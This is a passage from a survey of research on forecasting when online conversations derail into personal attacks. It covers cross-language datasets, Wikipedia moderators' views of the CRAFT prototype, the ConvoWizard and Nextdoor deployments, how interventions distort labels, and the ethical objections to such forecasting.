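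Dataset construction offers another explanation, since CGA-Wiki gives a model far fewer examples than ChangeMyView of rudeness that doesn't lead to derailment. But the cause could also be different norms, if debaters accept remarks that Wikipedia editors would resent, and the experiments can't tell these two explanations apart. The comparison behind Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard's noise explanation has the same limitation, because both the forum and the labels changed.

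Researchers could isolate the effect of the labels by having crowdworkers answer CGA-Wiki's question about personal attacks for the ChangeMyView conversations. This would change the labels while keeping the language and norms the same. To study the effect of norms, they could use the removals that Park and colleagues collected to train a forecaster on one subreddit and test it on another that discusses the same subject under different rules.

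### Languages other than English

Nearly all this research uses English conversations. One exception is *Social Orientation* (Morrill, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which uses a dataset built from Chinese Wikipedia's talk pages. A Chinese toxicity classifier found candidate conversations, and two native speakers checked them. The researchers then paired each toxic conversation with another from the same talk page, for a total of 468 conversations.

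GPT-4 labeled each English comment in CGA-Wiki with one of eight social orientations, such as "Warm-Agreeable" or "Arrogant-Calculating", which describe how assertive and how friendly a person is being. XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on those labels, then labeled the Chinese comments. At every training size, forecasters that used both the text and the labels did better than forecasters that used only the text.

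The labeler therefore transferred from English to Chinese well enough to be useful, even though GPT-4's labels had matched those of human annotators on only 20% to 30% of a sample of the English comments. But Morrill and colleagues trained the forecasters on Chinese conversations, so they did not test whether a forecaster trained in one language works in another.

A social orientation labeler trained on Wikipedia gave a similar benefit in English when used on ChangeMyView. With about 400 training conversations, a simple model that only counted social orientations was 62.0% accurate, compared with 57.0% for a small language model reading the text. With the full training set, the language model was more accurate, at 64.8% compared with 62.7%.

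Detection research covers more languages than forecasting research. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) measures toxicity in Reddit threads in German, Turkish, Spanish, Dutch, Arabic and English, but only in comments already posted.

The Chinese dataset would allow a direct test of transfer between languages. Researchers could train XLM-R on CGA-Wiki to forecast derailment, then run it on the Chinese conversations without further training. Both datasets come from Wikipedia talk pages, and in both, a classifier found candidates that people then checked. Differences in labeling would therefore matter less than they do between Wikipedia and ChangeMyView, although the norms of the two Wikipedias may differ.

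## Use by moderators and participants

Researchers have shown derailment forecasts to nine Wikipedia administrators and to several dozen members of ChangeMyView, and the neighborhood network Nextdoor has built them into its product. The people who tried the forecasts mostly liked them, and there is some evidence that warnings change how people write. None of these projects has shown that forecasts prevent attacks.

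### How Wikipedia's administrators watch tense discussions

For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues spent about an hour interviewing each of nine administrators who moderate Wikipedia's talk pages. They found participants by asking each administrator to recommend others, so the nine may not be typical.

Wikipedia administrators already try to prevent quarrels. Some join a discussion as ordinary participants and steer it back to the article. Others leave one neutral comment that addresses each side's concerns, or remind everybody to discuss the content instead of each other. They can only take informal steps because Wikipedia's rules don't allow them to block or restrict anyone before an offense.

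Even informal steps can backfire. One administrator now intervenes less often because editors tend to assume that an uninvited administrator is about to punish someone. If this administrator knows one of the people involved, a private message seems to work better than a public comment.

Administrators also have a practical reason to act early. If they block a rude but productive editor, Wikipedia may lose that person's work, but if they tolerate the rudeness, other editors may leave. An early calming comment, if it works, avoids both problems.

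All nine moderators thought they could sometimes see derailment coming. Four were confident they could do so anywhere on Wikipedia, four thought they could only in particular contexts and without much confidence, and one only on a few topics among people they knew. Five relied on what people had written. The other four relied entirely on background information, such as the topic, the number of participants and their experience. Participants' experience may be a poor guide, since it predicted derailment barely better than chance in CGA-Wiki.

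Administrators had a harder time finding and following the conversations that needed attention. One knew of 60 or 65 that were always at risk, far too many to watch. This administrator usually waited for someone to ask for help or came across trouble by accident. Wikipedia's software had no easy way to alert administrators to new comments in a discussion, so another kept browser tabs open as reminders.

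### A ranked list of conversations

Schluger and colleagues built a prototype website that ran CRAFT on live conversations from eight talk pages where they expected conflict, including those for Donald Trump, Covid-19 and global warming. The site listed the conversations in order of estimated risk, with darker red for higher risk and an arrow showing how the latest comment had changed the estimate. Clicking on a conversation opened its full text, with CRAFT's estimate after every comment.

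Moderators can use a ranked list without a threshold, starting at the top and stopping when they run out of time. The number of false alarms they read depends on how far down they go, but the order still has to be good. In the researchers' example, a discussion about how to spell Korean names in the Latin alphabet came first, with a score of 0.78, and a thread whose title insulted Donald Trump came second, at 0.62.

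Five of the nine administrators said the scores and arrows would help them find conversations at risk. They also asked for more information:

- Three wanted to know how old a conversation was, because one that has been quiet for days is probably over.
- Three wanted a summary of its latest part, since arguments often drift away from the original topic.
- Five wanted information about the participants, such as their usernames, time on Wikipedia or earlier activity.
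- Several wanted to know why a conversation might derail, and even which comment would set it off.

Wikipedians call it civil POV ("point of view") pushing when an editor follows every rule of politeness but presses the same opinion until somebody loses their temper. Administrators want to treat the person who was provoked more leniently. Schluger and colleagues warn that the forecasting model CRAFT can't identify the provoker, because it learns which comments tend to precede attacks, not what causes them.

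The administrators read several conversations first without scores and then with them, and generally said that CRAFT's estimates matched their own impressions. Nobody checked how the conversations ended, so this agreement shows that the estimates seemed reasonable to experienced people but does not establish that they were accurate. The administrators used the prototype only during the interviews, so the study also doesn't show whether it would save time or prevent attacks.

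The forecasting task does not capture every outcome that matters to administrators. One administrator thought CRAFT's final estimate of the risk of derailment in a tense conversation was too high because the angry editor would probably leave Wikipedia. CGA-Wiki would count that ending as civil, but administrators who worry about losing editors would not consider it a success.

### ConvoWizard's advice to participants

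Chang and colleagues gave forecasts to participants on ChangeMyView. Their browser tool, ConvoWizard, warns people who are about to reply in a tense conversation. It also checks the draft reply every five seconds by running CRAFT on the conversation with the draft added at the end. The tool shows a warning on a red background if the draft raises the estimated risk, and turns the background green if the draft lowers the risk in a tense conversation.

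The messages mention only "tension", because the researchers didn't want to blame anyone or tell people what to post. They also accepted only people with a history of taking part in ChangeMyView, since a troll could use the tool to find out which replies would cause the most trouble. The forum's moderators helped plan the study and announced it to members.

In the first phase, participants used the tool for 30 days, and 47 completed a survey afterwards. The second phase was a 60-day randomized experiment, which 14 people finished. The first time a participant replied to a comment under a post, the tool randomly selected whether to show or hide its advice for all of that person's replies under that post. It recorded the drafts and CRAFT's estimates in both cases.

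The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies. The same person wrote both replies in a pair, one with advice and one without, in conversations of similar estimated risk.

| Measure | Tense, advice hidden | Tense, advice shown | Not tense, advice hidden | Not tense, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time spent drafting | 174 seconds | 190 seconds | 124 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Correlation between time and estimated risk | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
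| Replies in a formal style | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

In tense conversations, people who saw the advice spent 9% longer on their replies, wrote more formally and asked more questions. All three differences were statistically significant. CRAFT's estimate also tended to fall slightly as they wrote, whereas it tended to rise slightly when the advice was hidden.

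These effects are small and uncertain. Drafting time also rose by 7% in conversations that were not tense. That increase was not significant, but it is so close to the 9% rise in tense conversations that the study can't establish whether the effect was specific to them. The tests also treated the replies as independent, although they came from a small group of volunteers with an unusual interest in civility.

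Lower estimates are also weak evidence of calmer replies, because CRAFT's estimates were used both to warn participants and to measure the result. One participant kept rewording replies until the orange warning disappeared. Another avoided "you" and certain other words, even in messages that weren't confrontational. Removing a word that CRAFT associates with attacks will lower its estimate even if the other person finds the reply just as irritating. Chang and colleagues did not measure how other people responded or whether the conversations derailed, but they suggest studying both in later research.

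### What participants thought of the warnings

Participants' opinions of the tool were more positive than its measured effects. In the survey, 77% found the advice on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 68% thought the estimates were at least as good as their own intuition. Fifty-four percent said the tool had kept them out of fights, and the same share said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. Nobody can check these last two claims, because they are about what would have happened without the tool.

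Participants' main complaint was false alarms, which 62% considered a common problem, compared with 34% for missed tension. This fits CRAFT's high false positive rate on ChangeMyView. However, participants couldn't see how a conversation would have gone without the warning, so some warnings they considered false alarms may have been justified.

False alarms also made the correct warnings less useful. One participant stopped paying much attention to the advice on drafts because it changed so often, and another said that everything seemed to be in danger of tension. Almost half (49%) wanted the tool to be more transparent. It showed that a draft might raise tension but not which part to change.

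### Reminders on Nextdoor

Nextdoor (2022) announced its Constructive Conversations Reminder on 3 May 2022, starting in the United States. A model checks the whole comment thread, not just individual comments, for signs that the discussion may become heated. If it detects any, a person sees a reminder with tips on empathetic discussion before starting to write. Kim and colleagues cite a post about the feature by Cathleen Li, published the same day on Nextdoor's engineering blog, as an example of forecasting in a real product.

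Nextdoor's announcements don't include a measurement of this reminder's effect. In its 2022 announcement, Nextdoor said that people edited or withheld over 34% of posts and comments after a reminder, but that figure is for two older features that detect offensive or racist language in a draft. In its report on 2022, Nextdoor also announced a 35% fall in content reported as harmful. That fall isn't evidence of fewer personal attacks, because Nextdoor uses "harmful" for matters such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and classes insults and rudeness as "hurtful".

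Nextdoor also used reminders in discussions of the 2022 US midterm elections. Engadget's *Nextdoor is trying to prevent neighbors from arguing about the midterms* reports that the reminders appeared when a program detected or predicted hurtful or harmful language. People edited or withheld their posts nearly 30% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate reminders based on predictions from those based on detections.

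In 2023, Nextdoor added a language model to its Kindness Reminder, which appears when a draft may break the rules. The model suggests a more constructive version that the writer can accept or ignore. According to Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2024), 26% of people who saw a suggestion used it. Reminders with and without suggestions together led people to edit or withhold 36% of their drafts, the same share as in 2022, so there is no sign that the suggestions persuaded more people to reconsider. The suggestions may have improved the edits, but the report doesn't compare edits made with and without them.

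Nextdoor also credits the two kinds of reminder with a 15% reduction in new content that broke its rules. This is closer to the outcome that matters, but the company doesn't say what comparison produced the figure. In March 2026, Nextdoor (2026) again praised its AI-powered Kindness Reminders for helping neighbors resolve conflicts early. It gave no figures for this and did not mention the Constructive Conversations Reminder.

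In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with seven large Reddit communities and 893 people. They invited people who had recently posted toxic content to have a "rehabilitative" conversation with a language-model chatbot. Like the Kindness Reminder, this intervention depends on detection. A chatbot that joined a civil conversation because of a forecast would be talking to people who had done nothing wrong, and they might react very differently.

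### How acting on a forecast changes the labels

A forecaster appears less accurate when its warnings help moderators prevent derailment. If a moderator calms a conversation that was about to derail, it stays civil and the correct warning counts as a false alarm.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 conversations would derail without intervention, and that a system catches 38 of them and raises 326 false alarms, as in the earlier example with Gemma 2. Suppose also that moderators act on every alert and prevent half of the 38 attacks.

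| | No intervention | Moderators prevent half of the forecast attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the record | 50 | 31 |
| Recorded attacks that the system forecast | 38 | 19 |
| Apparent false alarms | 326 | 345 |
| Apparent precision | 10% | 5% |
| Apparent recall | 76% | 61% |

The system forecasts as well as before, but its measured precision has halved. If moderators prevented every attack it forecast, its measured precision and recall would both be zero.

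Retraining on these records would make the forecaster worse. For example, a certain kind of argument might end in an attack 40% of the time if left alone and 20% of the time if a moderator steps in. After a few months of interventions, a new model would estimate the risk at 20% and might stop raising alerts. Moderators would then stop stepping in, and the rate would go back up to 40%.

The cause is that each conversation has two possible outcomes. Let Y₀ be 1 if it would end in an attack without an intervention, and Y₁ be 1 if it would do so with one. A forecaster should estimate

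P(Y₀ = 1 | u₁, …, uₖ)

but the record contains Y₁ for every conversation in which somebody acted. The error can also go the other way. If an administrator's arrival makes an editor angry enough to attack someone, Y₀ is 0 and Y₁ is 1, and a false alarm looks like a correct forecast.

Existing datasets probably have a mild form of this problem, since Wikipedia's administrators calmed discussions without software. A widely used forecaster would make it much worse, because it would concentrate interventions in the conversations it rated as risky.

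### Withholding some alerts at random

A randomized holdout would solve much of this problem. For a random share of the conversations that trigger an alert, the system would record the alert but show it to nobody. Moderators would still deal with any attack in the usual way. Because nobody saw the alerts, the outcomes of these conversations would give the system's true precision. Comparing them with conversations in which people saw the alert would show whether the intervention works.

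The held-out conversations can also supply labels for retraining. If the system withholds a share h of its alerts, each held-out conversation should count 1/h times in training. With a 20% holdout, each one counts five times, once for itself and four times for conversations whose outcomes the alerts may have changed. Conversations that never triggered an alert count once, and those in which somebody saw an alert are left out.

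In the example above, an attack followed 10% of alerts without an intervention and 5% of alerts with one. By a standard calculation, detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 410 alerts in each group. That means about 2,300 conversations if the system withholds half of its alerts. About 20 attacks would occur that moderators could otherwise have prevented. This may be acceptable for a short trial, because without one, nobody knows whether the interventions prevent attacks or provoke them. Afterwards, withholding a smaller share of alerts could keep supplying labels.

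ConvoWizard's experiment came close to this design, since it recorded CRAFT's estimates while hiding the advice at random. But it randomized each participant separately, so someone whose advice was hidden could have been replying to someone who had seen a warning. To measure the effect on whole conversations, the system would have to show the advice to everyone in a conversation or to no one.

People may also remember earlier advice. A participant who has learned to avoid "you" will probably keep avoiding it when no warning appears, which would make the held-out conversations calmer than if the tool had never been used. A trial could avoid this by withholding the tool from some communities entirely, but it would need many communities.

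### Objections and replies

One objection is that forecasting penalizes people for things they haven't said. Schluger and colleagues accept that moderators could misuse a forecast to shut down a conversation or blame its participants in advance. They reply that moderators should respond only with informal steps, as Wikipedia's rules already require. This protects participants well from blocks and bans, but less well from suspicion. If editors take an administrator's friendly comment as a threat, a false alarm harms them even when nobody punishes them.

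Private advice avoids that drawback because nobody else sees the warning and the writer can ignore it, but it creates a privacy problem. ConvoWizard sent unfinished drafts to the researchers' server and stored them, so its records could include words that people had decided not to post. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform that did this for everybody would collect discarded remarks from all its users. Running the model on the user's device would reduce this problem.

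Forecasts could also discourage legitimate disagreement. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that incivility is hardest to distinguish from disagreement in debates on controversial subjects, and that warnings about tone may silence some groups more than others. In their survey, 62% of participants said they were generally less likely to join a discussion if they thought it might turn uncivil. If a warning creates that impression, some people may leave a debate that would have gone well. A trial should therefore count abandoned replies as well as attacks, since a forum could reduce attacks by driving people away.

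Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Toxicity classifiers have mistaken African American English for abuse, and researchers have studied forecasters much less closely. Schluger and colleagues worry that using people's past scores, as one administrator suggested, would give people lasting reputations based on such errors. Someone whose ordinary writing scores high would start every conversation under suspicion.

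Personal records contain useful information. On Nextdoor, fewer than 0.5% of members write nearly 60% of the content that moderators remove. But these members also post many positive and useful things. On CNN.com, the preceding posts in a discussion predicted trolling better than a person's own record did. A forecaster can therefore rely largely on the preceding posts, without profiling anyone.

The usual response to worries about errors is that a person should make the final decision. Tran and colleagues recommend using forecasts only under human supervision, and telling people about their use both in advance and whenever a forecast affects them. The administrators wanted similar safeguards, and one would trust a tool to flag a heated discussion but not to recommend whom to block.

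A moderator who reads a flagged conversation can dismiss a false alarm, but the model's ranking still determines which conversations moderators read. If a model overestimates the risk whenever certain people write, moderators will watch those people more closely and find more of their offenses, even if everyone offends at the same rate. Moderators could check for this by also reading a random sample of conversations that the model ranked low.

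Schluger and colleagues also argue that keeping the present system causes harm of its own. When moderators wait for an attack, its target has to read it, and the moderators often have to read a lot of abuse themselves. This is a good reason to test forecasts, particularly when the response is only a closer look or private advice. It doesn't justify stronger measures, because if most of a model's alerts are wrong, those measures would mainly affect people who were never going to attack anyone.
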